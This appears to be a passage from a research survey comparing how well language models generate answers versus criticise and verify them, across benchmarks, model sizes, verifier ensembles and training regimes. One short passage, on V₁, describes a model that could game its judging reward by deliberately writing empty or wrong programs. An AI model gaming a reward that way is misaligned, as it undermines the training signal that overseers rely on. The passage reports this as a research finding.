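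Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) also score verdicts in *CriticBench*, but use F1 for flagging wrong answers instead of plain accuracy. Luo and colleagues had already used the same name for their own test set. Lin and colleagues tested 17 models on 3,800 answers to mathematical, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, coding and algorithmic problems. They argue that verdicts are the most practical measure, because detailed marking criteria suit only particular tasks, human ratings are expensive and GPT-4's ratings can be biased.

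The table compares sizes within three model families. The critics saw a few worked examples before judging the answers.

| Model family | Size | Own answers correct | F1 for flagging wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, pre-trained only | 7B | 31.7% | 41.3 |
| Llama-2, pre-trained only | 13B | 39.4% | 32.5 |
| Llama-2, pre-trained only | 70B | 55.5% | 52.5 |
| Llama-2 chat | 7B | 34.2% | 42.3 |
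| Llama-2 chat | 13B | 41.7% | 47.8 |
| Llama-2 chat | 70B | 51.5% | 59.9 |
| Vicuna | 7B | 32.0% | 40.6 |
| Vicuna | 13B | 39.6% | 46.1 |
| Vicuna | 33B | 42.3% | 51.8 |

Across all the models, Lin and colleagues found that generation and critique scores improved at nearly the same rate. Both scores rose by similar amounts in the Llama-2 chat and Vicuna families. The pre-trained Llama-2 models were an exception, since the 13-billion-parameter version answered more questions correctly than the smallest one but was worse at flagging errors.

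The comparison is less informative than it looks because accuracy and F1 are different scales. About 51.6% of the answers in the benchmark were wrong. A critic that guessed at random would have an F1 of 50.8, but one that flagged every answer as wrong would score 68.1, higher than any model in the table. Only GPT-4 beat that score with the same kind of prompt, at 86.0. A larger model could therefore raise its F1 just by flagging more answers.

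When Vicuna-13B had to give a verdict immediately, it flagged 22% of the answers and had an F1 of 41.0. When it had to analyse each answer first, it flagged only 4.8% and its F1 fell to 11.8. If these rates cover all the answers together, about 69% of its flags were right under both prompts, and F1 fell almost entirely because it flagged fewer answers.

Lin and colleagues also found that some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model did itself, or better. However, GPT-4 was right more often when it answered the benchmark's questions from scratch (74.3%) than when it criticised and revised the benchmark's answers (70.0%).

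### Benchmarks that score the written critique

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores the text of a critique as well as its verdict, because a verdict can be right even if the explanation is wrong. It tested 35 models on nine tasks, including translation, summarisation, mathematics and code. GPT-4 rated each critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique that had a fixed score of 8. GPT-4 drafted the references, and people then checked and corrected them.

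The references made GPT-4's ratings of critiques more reliable. In a check, the ratings' correlation with human judgement was 66 with the references and 47 without them, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The average correlation for human raters was 79.

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for tasks that combine text and images, with GPT-4o writing the references and GPT-4.1 rating the critiques. Both benchmarks compare sizes within model families. The verdict scores in the table can't be compared between the two benchmarks, because *CriticEval* measures how closely a model's quality ratings follow human ratings, while *MM-CRITIC* measures how often the model correctly judges an answer as right or wrong.

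| Benchmark and family | Sizes | Verdict score | Written critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CriticEval*, Llama-2 chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | 20.8, 30.6, 32.8 | 3.44, 3.70, 4.12 |
| *CriticEval*, Qwen chat | 7B, 14B, 72B | −8.1, 14.3, 42.6 | 4.05, 4.81, 5.57 |
| *CriticEval*, InternLM2 | 7B, 20B | 49.1, 58.6 | 5.20, 6.03 |
| *MM-CRITIC*, Gemma-3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 54.6%, 74.2%, 78.3% | 5.40, 6.53, 7.08 |
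| *MM-CRITIC*, Qwen2.5-VL | 7B, 32B, 72B | 77.7%, 82.9%, 83.4% | 4.77, 8.22, 6.91 |

Larger models usually wrote better critiques, but the model family mattered at least as much. The smallest InternLM2 model outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, which was ten times its size. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote much better critiques than the 72-billion-parameter one by this measure, although its verdicts were slightly less accurate.

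Zeng and colleagues say that scores improve consistently with size within each model family, but the Qwen2.5-VL scores don't fit that pattern. They also report that GPT-4.1 tends to give higher scores to longer and more elaborate critiques. The smaller model may have written more, or been better trained for this kind of task.

*CriticEval* also found that models criticised better answers less well, with the average critique score falling from 5.14 on low-quality answers to 4.66 on high-quality ones. People classified 9% of the errors in low-quality answers as subtle, compared with 48% in high-quality answers. The drop in score is smaller than the gain from the smallest to the largest model in the Llama-2 family (0.68) or the Qwen family (1.52). This suggests that a larger model could still criticise its own answers better than a smaller model criticises its own, even if the larger model's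 answers are better, as in the 2022 study. But the drop is an average over all the models, and switching to a different generator could have a larger effect. On image tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that medium-quality answers were the hardest to criticise.

Higher critique scores also went with better revisions. On mathematics and code, InternLM2-20B corrected 10.3% of answers with its own feedback and 50.5% with the human-checked references. The gap probably overstates the benefit of better criticism alone, because the references were written with access to the correct answers and may have revealed them. Across the tested models, self-written feedback on these tasks did slightly worse than no feedback (13.0% compared with 14.4%). The 2022 finding that direct revision is a strong alternative therefore wasn't limited to summaries.

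### Training can matter more than size

Training on critiques can affect scores much more than size differences within a model family. In *CriticBench*, two 13-billion-parameter models trained as critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, had F1 scores of 65.3 and 61.1, compared with 51.4 for GPT-3.5 under a similar prompt. All three scores are below the 68.1 for flagging everything, so the critics' advantage may come partly from flagging errors more readily. In Lan and colleagues' evaluation of written critiques, Auto-J scored 4.21 and UltraCM 4.12, about the same as Llama-2 chat with 70 billion parameters.

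*DeepCritic* (2025) reports that general-purpose models judge answers better as they get larger, but that training can also greatly improve a small model. Fine-tuning on 4,500 carefully written critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning on automatically built examples then raised it to 63.5. With a larger and better set of examples, the small critic beat GPT-4o on five of six test sets.

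Training to reason may also help. *RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether the revised answer is correct. In its main comparison, only o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, improved its answers by critiquing them, and its critiques also helped most with other models' answers. Size is therefore a poor guide to critique quality when the models being compared were trained differently.

*MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, object to flawed inputs without being asked. The models gave any critical response in only about a third of cases. Scores differed by less than 10 points between sizes in the same family, but by more than 30 between some families, and the paper concludes that training matters more than size. However, the benchmark tests criticism of questions, and a model that doesn't object may still be able to find the flaw when asked.

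*MM-CRITIC* therefore still offers the clearest comparison of model sizes among these newer benchmarks, but it covers image tasks and models that are no longer current. It also uses fixed answers, so it can't show whether the largest models have become better at criticising their own mistakes.

Fixed answers also require someone to know which ones are wrong, which is harder for more difficult questions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes accepting an answer if no critic can find a flaw that a judge can confirm within a set budget. The resulting model rankings were stable, agreed with other benchmarks and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced people as judges. But an answer that passes today may fail when better critics appear. If generators improved faster than critics, more wrong answers would pass, and scores would rise even if accuracy did not.

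## Verification compared with generation across model sizes and pairings

Scoring written critiques requires human graders or a strong judge model, so studies that pair many generators with many checkers usually measure verdicts instead. A program can compare thousands of verdicts with an answer key, and researchers can calculate the generation-verification gap for each pairing.

These gaps don't measure critique ability. A model may detect a flaw without stating it, which the discriminator-critique gap measures. It may also reach the right verdict without finding the flaw. In *Variation in Verification*, verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the two answers. A verifier that gets 12 can reject an answer of 15 without knowing which step went wrong. Its verdict is useful for filtering but would hardly help anyone fix the answer.

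### Models that check their own answers

Song and colleagues measured how much models gain by filtering their own answers. They used base models, which have had no further training as assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in GSM8K and MATH, then judged each answer once.

The model judged answers in several ways. In multiple choice, it wrote no reasoning, and the score was the probability it gave to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In reasoned scoring, it wrote a justification of up to 50 words and then a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, it compared answers in pairs, and the winners went on to the next round.

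The table shows results on GSM8K with reasoned scoring, keeping only answers that scored at least 8. The last column, calculated from the average accuracies before and after filtering, roughly measures how well each model separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A value of 1 means filtering did not change the average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Odds of a right answer multiplied by |
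|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.01 points | −0.1% | 1.00 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 0.95 points | 3.1% | 1.04 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.14 points | 6.9% | 1.09 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.84 points | 5.5% | 1.08 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | 1.69 points | 8.0% | 1.08 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | 1.84 points | 8.4% | 1.09 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.47 points | 15.0% | 1.14 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.25 points | 0.4% | 1.02 |
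| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 0.97 points | 1.8% | 1.06 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.44 points | 12.2% | 1.15 |

The relative gap rose with model size, apart from a dip at Qwen-1.5 7B. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. The slope differs between model families. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and in the Qwen-1.5 family it stayed near two points from 4 billion parameters upwards.

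Between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the Qwen-1.5 models separated their right and wrong answers about equally well. The relative gap still rose slightly because the larger models made fewer errors, so a gain of about two points was a larger share of them. Only the 72-billion-parameter model was clearly better at separating its answers, and even its accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 77.0% with filtering. One reason may be that the models gave high scores too readily, since 10 was the most common score.

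Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models can't improve by filtering their own answers. That is roughly right with reasoned scoring, but results with multiple choice are mixed. Qwen-2 0.5B's accuracy rose by as much as 4.6 points when it used multiple choice and kept its highest-rated answers to each question, but fell by 6.6 points when it used a fixed cut-off of 0.8 instead. Multiple choice also failed on some much larger models, lowering Qwen-1.5 14B's accuracy by 5.6 points in one version.

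The trend was less reliable in models with further training. Neither Qwen-1.5-Chat nor Qwen-2.5-Instruct showed it. Llama-2-Chat did, but that family has only three sizes.

### Whether newer models still gain

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Their main comparison covers 21 post-trained models, which are base models trained further to become assistants or reasoning models. Larger models gave more accurate verdicts. But models gained little from checking their own answers, and those that solved more problems gained no more than the others. The gain was negligible in the strongest families, Qwen3 and a set of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

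It would be easy to conclude that self-checking doesn't improve with scale, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues. However, the two studies use different measures. Lu and colleagues calculate "verifier gain", which is

share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

This is a form of the absolute gap, in which Song and colleagues also found no trend. Lu and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the older models in the earlier study, but the choice of measure could explain much of it. The absolute gap shrinks as a generator nears 100% accuracy, even if the verifier is just as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

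A flat gain therefore doesn't show that stronger models are worse at checking themselves. The share of wrong answers that a model accepts is better evidence, because the ceiling on accuracy doesn't affect it. Lu and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy accepted more of their own wrong answers. The errors in those answers may have been subtler, but a user would still be relying on a check that missed more of them.

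Verifier gain can also overstate the benefit of filtering, because it pools the answers to all the problems. If a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, a perfect verifier will accept only right answers. The verifier gain is then 50 points, even though filtering can't produce a right answer to the second problem. Song and colleagues filter the answers to each problem separately and would find no improvement. The tiny gains from self-checking are therefore unlikely to come from an overly strict measure.

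Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from filtering because they already check their work while answering. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this explanation is right, a model's accuracy before filtering already includes some of the benefit of checking. But a model can write "wait" without catching an error, and the model families differ in many other ways.

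Post-training itself seems to matter, since in both Qwen families that Lu and colleagues compared, it made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the absolute gain from self-checking doesn't grow with ability among post-trained models. Lu and colleagues don't report a relative gap, so their results don't show whether Song and colleagues' trend continues in reasoning models.

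### Pairing different generators and verifiers

When a model checks its own output, changing its size changes both the generator and the verifier. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by pairing models of different sizes in a grid, using the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the other model held fixed, the absolute gap rose as the verifier got stronger and fell as the generator got stronger. A weak verifier sometimes gave a strong generator no help.

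The gap shrank for the stronger generators, which suggests that their errors were harder to recognise. A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the fall. The Llama-2 models' accuracy on GSM8K ranges from 12% to 48%, and within that range a filter that worked equally well on every generator would produce a larger absolute gap for the stronger ones, because they have more right answers to keep.

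*Variation in Verification* tests 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about written passages. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison includes only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems.

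A judge model checked wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer of these when the generator was stronger. Stronger generators more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Two reasoning models used as verifiers also rejected fewer of the stronger generators' wrong answers.

A verifier's usefulness may depend on its similarity to the generator as well as its own strength. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped more when the generator came from a different family, and that they accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. This is a reason for developers to avoid having a model review its own work. However, the generators from other families that were paired with the strongest verifiers were often weaker, and weaker generators' errors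 are easier to catch. Some of the apparent benefit of using another family may therefore come from this difference in strength.

### When a weak verifier does as well as a strong one

Problem difficulty mainly affects whether verifiers recognise right answers. In *Variation in Verification*, verifiers accepted more right answers as problems got easier, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Verifiers' habit of solving the problem first helps explain this. When GPT-4o rejected right answers to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

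This behavior can make a verifier worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, and it accepts half of the wrong answers if the generator's errors are split evenly between the two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Verifiers did score below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

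Across all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, but the relationship changed with difficulty:

- **Hard problems:** In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even as verifiers became better at solving the problems.
- **Medium problems:** Verdicts improved steadily with the verifier's ability to solve the problems.
- **Easy problems:** Verifiers that solved nearly all the problems still differed in how well they judged answers. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B were almost equally good at solving but about 10 points apart at verifying.

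The result on easy problems shows that a model can be able to answer a question and still miss a subtle error in another answer to it, so checking is at least partly a separate skill.

*Variation in Verification* also compares Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as filters. The smaller verifier came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators. Neither verifier helped much in these cases, with gains of about 10 points or less. A developer could save money there by using the smaller model, but might save more by not filtering.

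Because filtering helped weaker generators more, it brought them closer to stronger ones. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, and filtering with GPT-4o's verdicts reduced the difference to 2.5 points. This was one of the better cases; over each full set of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator.

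### Tasks where checking helps little

The gap also depends on the task. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions. Accuracy in the Qwen-2 family rose from 6.5% to 41.5% with model size, but no model in any family gained even one point from filtering. They used only multiple-choice verification, which had failed on some models in mathematics, so this result alone is weak evidence that checking can't help with factual questions.

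Lu and colleagues had verifiers reason before judging and found a similar pattern. Verifiers helped more with mathematics word problems, competition problems, sudoku and logical formulas than with questions about science, social science or common sense. They also helped less with matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues point out that checking a matrix product has no shortcut comparable to the one for checking a completed sudoku.

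On Song and colleagues' small sudokus, only some of the largest models gained from filtering. Qwen-2 72B's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, but Llama-2 70B, despite its similar size, went from solving 0.86% of the puzzles to solving none, because it had rejected all of its right answers. Song and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, models had probably seen many examples of mathematics being checked but few of sudokus being checked.

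### What happens after repeated self-training

In another experiment, Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answer GSM8K problems. Each model filtered its own answers and was then fine-tuned on those that passed. They repeated the process with the updated model as both generator and verifier.

The absolute gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. On MATH, this took about four rounds. With multiple-choice verification, the gap disappeared after one round in the 7-billion-parameter model. This would be expected if fine-tuning teaches a model to write answers it would already accept, because it then has fewer answers to reject in the next round.

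Some of the early improvement in accuracy came from better formatting, not from checking. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from, because they had become better at putting their answers in the required format. Measuring only accuracy after training would have exaggerated the benefit of self-verification.

The training also made the 7-billion-parameter model's answers less varied. The model became more likely to find a right answer within a few attempts, but less likely to find one within many. Song and colleagues suspected that it was settling on wrong answers that the verifier accepted. They tested this by filtering with an answer key instead, and the loss of variety disappeared. The loss returned with Qwen-1.5 72B as the verifier, so a stronger verifier wasn't enough to prevent it.

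### Combining several weak verifiers

If verifiers make different mistakes, combining them may catch errors that one alone would miss. Song and colleagues found low correlations between the scores from different methods, even when the same model produced all the scores. They kept only answers that passed multiple choice and two kinds of reasoned judgement. For Qwen-2 72B on GSM8K, this raised the absolute gap to 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 points for the methods used separately.

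In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined up to 33 open reward and judge models in a system called Weaver. Some verifiers were much more accurate than others, so a simple average would give the poor ones too much influence. Weaver uses very few labelled answers to estimate how much to trust each verifier.

Weaver first turns every score into "accept" or "reject" and discards the least useful verifiers. Let π be the share of answers that are right, and suppose that verifier i accepts a share aᵢ of the right answers and bᵢ of the wrong ones. If verifiers i and j make their mistakes independently, the share of answers that both accept is

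πaᵢaⱼ + (1 − π)bᵢbⱼ

The researchers can measure this share without a full answer key. They estimate π from a labelled 1% of the questions. With three or more verifiers, the rates at which they accept answers, separately and together, usually give enough equations to estimate every aᵢ and bᵢ. Each acceptance by verifier i multiplies the odds that an answer is right by aᵢ ÷ bᵢ.

Combining verifiers helps much more when their mistakes are independent. Suppose three verifiers each accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right. If their mistakes are independent, an answer that all three accept has a 98.5% chance of being right. If the three always agree, it has only an 80% chance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers helped less and less, partly because they shared biases on hard questions.

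In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and each method chose one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the generation-verification gap differently from Song and colleagues. They subtract the share of questions for which the method chose a right answer from the share with at least one right answer among the 100, so a smaller gap is better. The table shows averages over one mathematics benchmark and three multiple-choice benchmarks.

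| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 23.5 points |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 points |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 19.7 points |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 19.2 points |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 points |
| Answer key | 91.9% | 0 |

Weaver closed most of the gap, while the simple average barely improved on the first answer. A method that relied on self-verification did no better than the first answer, averaging 68.2% across its four scores. Weaver also slightly outperformed o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 86.7%, but o3-mini gave only one answer to each question.

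The answer-key result is a loose upper limit, because 100 attempts at a multiple-choice question can easily include a right answer by luck. The researchers also tried fitting separate weights for questions of different difficulty, but they measured difficulty by the ratio of right to wrong answers, which a developer wouldn't know without an answer key.

Weaver, which combines imperfect verifiers, helped at both model sizes tested. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, it scored 70.0%, against 57.2% for a majority vote. With a 70-billion-parameter generator and verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters, it scored 87.6%, against 71.6%. The verifiers were "weak" in that they made many mistakes, but they weren't all much smaller than the generator. The results show that combining imperfect verifiers can work well, but they don't test whether small verifiers can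 supervise a much larger model.

Running so many verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores. The smaller model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut total computation, including generating the answers, by about 97%. They trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so it may not work as well on a new kind of task.

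## Generation and verification tracked during training

Models of different sizes and families also differ in their training data and methods, so comparing them can't fully show whether a model that learns to answer better also learns to check better. Several studies rule out differences between model families by testing one model at successive stages of training, or by training copies of it in different ways.

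If a model checks its own answers, training changes both the answers and the checking, and the remaining errors may be subtler. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing every version of the model on the same answers from another model.

### One copy learns to solve and another to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes: 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy to solve mathematics problems and the other only to judge its own solutions. Both copies trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same problems.

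The first copy got a reward when its final answer matched the answer key. The second copy wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. The second copy then got a reward for predicting each mark correctly, but none for solving the problem. The researchers dropped problems on which all eight answers were wrong. They also kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the copy couldn't do well by always predicting the same mark.

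The table shows how accurately each version judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in checking. Results from the two smaller models support this, and at 3 billion parameters, training to solve problems made the verdicts worse. But at 7 billion, the same training improved checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge.

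That result weakens the general claim considerably. The paper's training curves illustrating the asymmetry come from the smallest model, and the researchers tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. The effect of learning to solve was +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points at the three sizes, with no clear trend. The table has no margins of error.

The paper doesn't report how many of the solutions were right, so readers can't compare these accuracies with the accuracy of a judge that approved everything. The smallest model started below 50%, so some of its large gain may have come from losing a bias toward rejection or from learning to give a readable verdict.

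The link between solving and judging may also depend on what the judge reads. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) measured whether models that scored higher on problems in their own field also judged answers better. When the judge saw only the final answer, the two abilities had a correlation of 0.63. When it saw the full reasoning, its judging could get worse as training improved its own answers. One possible reason is that a better solver can compare a final answer with its own, as verifiers did in *Variation in Verification*, without being better at finding a faulty step.

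### What judging teaches about solving

Chen and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether learning to judge helps a model solve problems. The table shows average accuracy and solution length across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Tokens per solution | Trained to judge | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
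| 7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Training models only to judge produced roughly the same average scores as training them to solve problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed about a quarter as many tokens when trained to judge. At that size, the model trained to judge scored higher than the one trained to solve on MATH-500 (74.7% compared with 70.9%) but lower on the harder AIME 2025 (11.7% compared with 18.1%).

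For the smallest model, the copy trained to solve problems was fairly easy to match, because that training had added only one or two percentage points of accuracy. The comparison between the copies doesn't include the untrained models, but another test includes the smallest one, using a majority vote over several answers. On MATH-500, accuracy was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the figures were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%.

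In the same test, the researchers combined the vote with the model's own verdicts on its answers. This raised the judging copy's accuracy to 56.4% on MATH-500 and 27.2% on OlympiadBench. The solving copy's accuracy fell to 53.0% on MATH-500 and rose only to 23.6% on OlympiadBench.

Chen and colleagues think the judging copy learned to detect when its reasoning was going wrong, so it used fewer tokens on needless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 turn solutions to 1,545 problems into partial solutions containing mistakes. Starting from these, the judging copy reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model did, and the solving copy only slightly more often. This is good evidence that the judging copy handled errors better, although it may sometimes have ignored the partial solution and started again.

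A simpler explanation is that judging also gave the model practice at solving problems. The paper's notation suggests that the judge saw the problem and the final answer but not the reasoning. If so, it would often have had to solve the problem to check the answer, and rewarding correct verdicts would have indirectly rewarded correct solutions. The result would then be weaker evidence about critique than it first appears.

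The solutions may also be shorter simply because reinforcement learning on solving often makes a model reason at greater length, while a reward for verdicts does not directly encourage longer solutions. Without the solution lengths before training, it's unclear whether training on judging shortened the solutions or simply did not lengthen them.

Training a model to judge responses can also improve its own answers outside mathematics. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that reads images and text to choose the better of two responses. It trained on about 40,000 pairs, with GPT's written explanations removed so that the model had to find its own reasons. The model became better at answering questions on a wide range of tasks.

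### Training one model on both skills

If a model learns partly different things from judging and solving, it might gain from practising both. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of combining them. The table compares these with the two single-skill versions, using average accuracy at solving problems on the same six benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
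| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every training step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging for 400 steps, then solving for 600 | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating periods of solving and judging | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between solving and judging worked best for the smallest and largest models, but it beat training on the better single skill by only 1.0 and 1.4 points. Judging first and solving afterwards did about as well as judging throughout, so there is little evidence here that judging helps a model learn more from later practice at solving. Judging also takes extra compute, because the model has to write solutions before it can judge them.

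Training both skills together can create a new way to exploit the reward. *V₁* (2026) trained a model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. This improved its first attempts compared with training on programming alone. But if the model practised on pairs in which both programs were wrong, it could start writing empty or obviously wrong programs to increase its reward for judging, since these are easy to judge correctly. The researchers therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

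### Verification as preparation for programming

Stronger evidence for starting with verification comes from a larger model. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Seed-OSS-36B, ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter model, on competitive programming and tested it on AetherCode, a set of 456 hard competition problems.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 examples of solving problems and 2,000 of checking programs. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to judge about 160,000 programs that came from earlier training runs and that unit tests had marked as right or wrong. The model could trace a program's steps and look for counterexamples before giving its verdict, but the reward depended only on the verdict. Finally, they trained the model to write correct programs.

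Throughout verification training, the model accepted about 96% of the correct programs. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%. If the mix of correct and wrong programs stayed the same, the share of wrong programs it accepted must have fallen by more than half.

The preparation also helped with writing programs. Accuracy levelled off at about 33% without it but reached about 38% with it for a similar number of tokens, which amounts to roughly 23 more problems solved. The prepared model kept improving when Zhang and colleagues allowed longer answers.

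The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning to verify, because the prepared model also had more training and more data. Both the programs it judged and the examples used to start its verification training came from earlier runs in which models had learned to write code. The experiment shows that verification training was useful preparation, but not that it was a better use of the extra computation than more training on solving problems, because no comparison model was trained that way with the same amount of computation.

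### More reliable answers or new solutions

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model right after verification training, before reinforcement learning on programming. Its accuracy on a single attempt had risen from about 20% to 26%. To see whether it could now solve different problems, they gave each version up to 256 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

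| Stage of training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | about 20% | 57–59% |
| After verification training | about 26% | 57–59% |
| After later training on programming | about 38% | about 73% |

Verification training made the model more likely to succeed on each attempt, but it didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve with many attempts. A small change in reliability can produce this pattern. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 independent attempts. Raising the chance per attempt to 5% makes a single attempt five times as likely to work, but raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts by only about eight points.

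Practice at programming seems to have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, while verification may have helped it avoid mistakes in methods it already knew. If this holds more widely, training a critic could make a generator more reliable without teaching it many new solutions.

The researchers also trained a version on the whole process of writing, checking and revising. They rewarded each correct verdict but did not reward the written analysis for helping the next revision. With about 160,000 tokens per problem, repeated checking and revision reached 49%, while writing independent programs and choosing among them by verdict reached 45%. Training a model's critiques only for accurate verdicts can therefore produce criticism that helps with repairs, although here the same model had also learned to use that criticism.

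Checking was still a weak point after this training. With eight attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct on 54% of problems. An early version chose a correct program on 43% of problems with one verdict per attempt and 48% with eight.

### Facts are easier to recognise before they can be recalled

*The Future of Facts* found that models could verify newly learned facts before they could generate them. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a treatment called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly how much text about them each model had been trained on.

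The researchers fine-tuned two models from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training data contained only the statements. After each pass through the data, they asked the model to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. They asked for each judgment in two ways, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model that tended to agree wouldn't score higher.

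In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some stages, a model judged answers with accuracy well above chance even though it could produce almost none of the correct answers itself. Larger models learned faster. The gap between verification and generation usually disappeared with more training, but it never fully disappeared in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't have seen the gap appear or disappear.

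The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models quickly lost much of their ability to produce the invented answers. Their verdicts also got worse, but more slowly, and levelled off at a higher score. The larger models kept more of this ability, as did models that had spent longer learning the invented facts.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models began to give the new answer and almost completely stopped giving the old one. But when asked to check answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. The training sentences never stated that the old answer was now wrong. A critic trained this way would approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give.

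### How guessing affects the gap

*The Future of Facts* looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. It used recent and widely reported events as facts that the models had probably seen more often. The models were generally weak at both answering and verifying questions about obscure facts, and strong at both for the best-known ones. For facts in between, they verified better than they answered.

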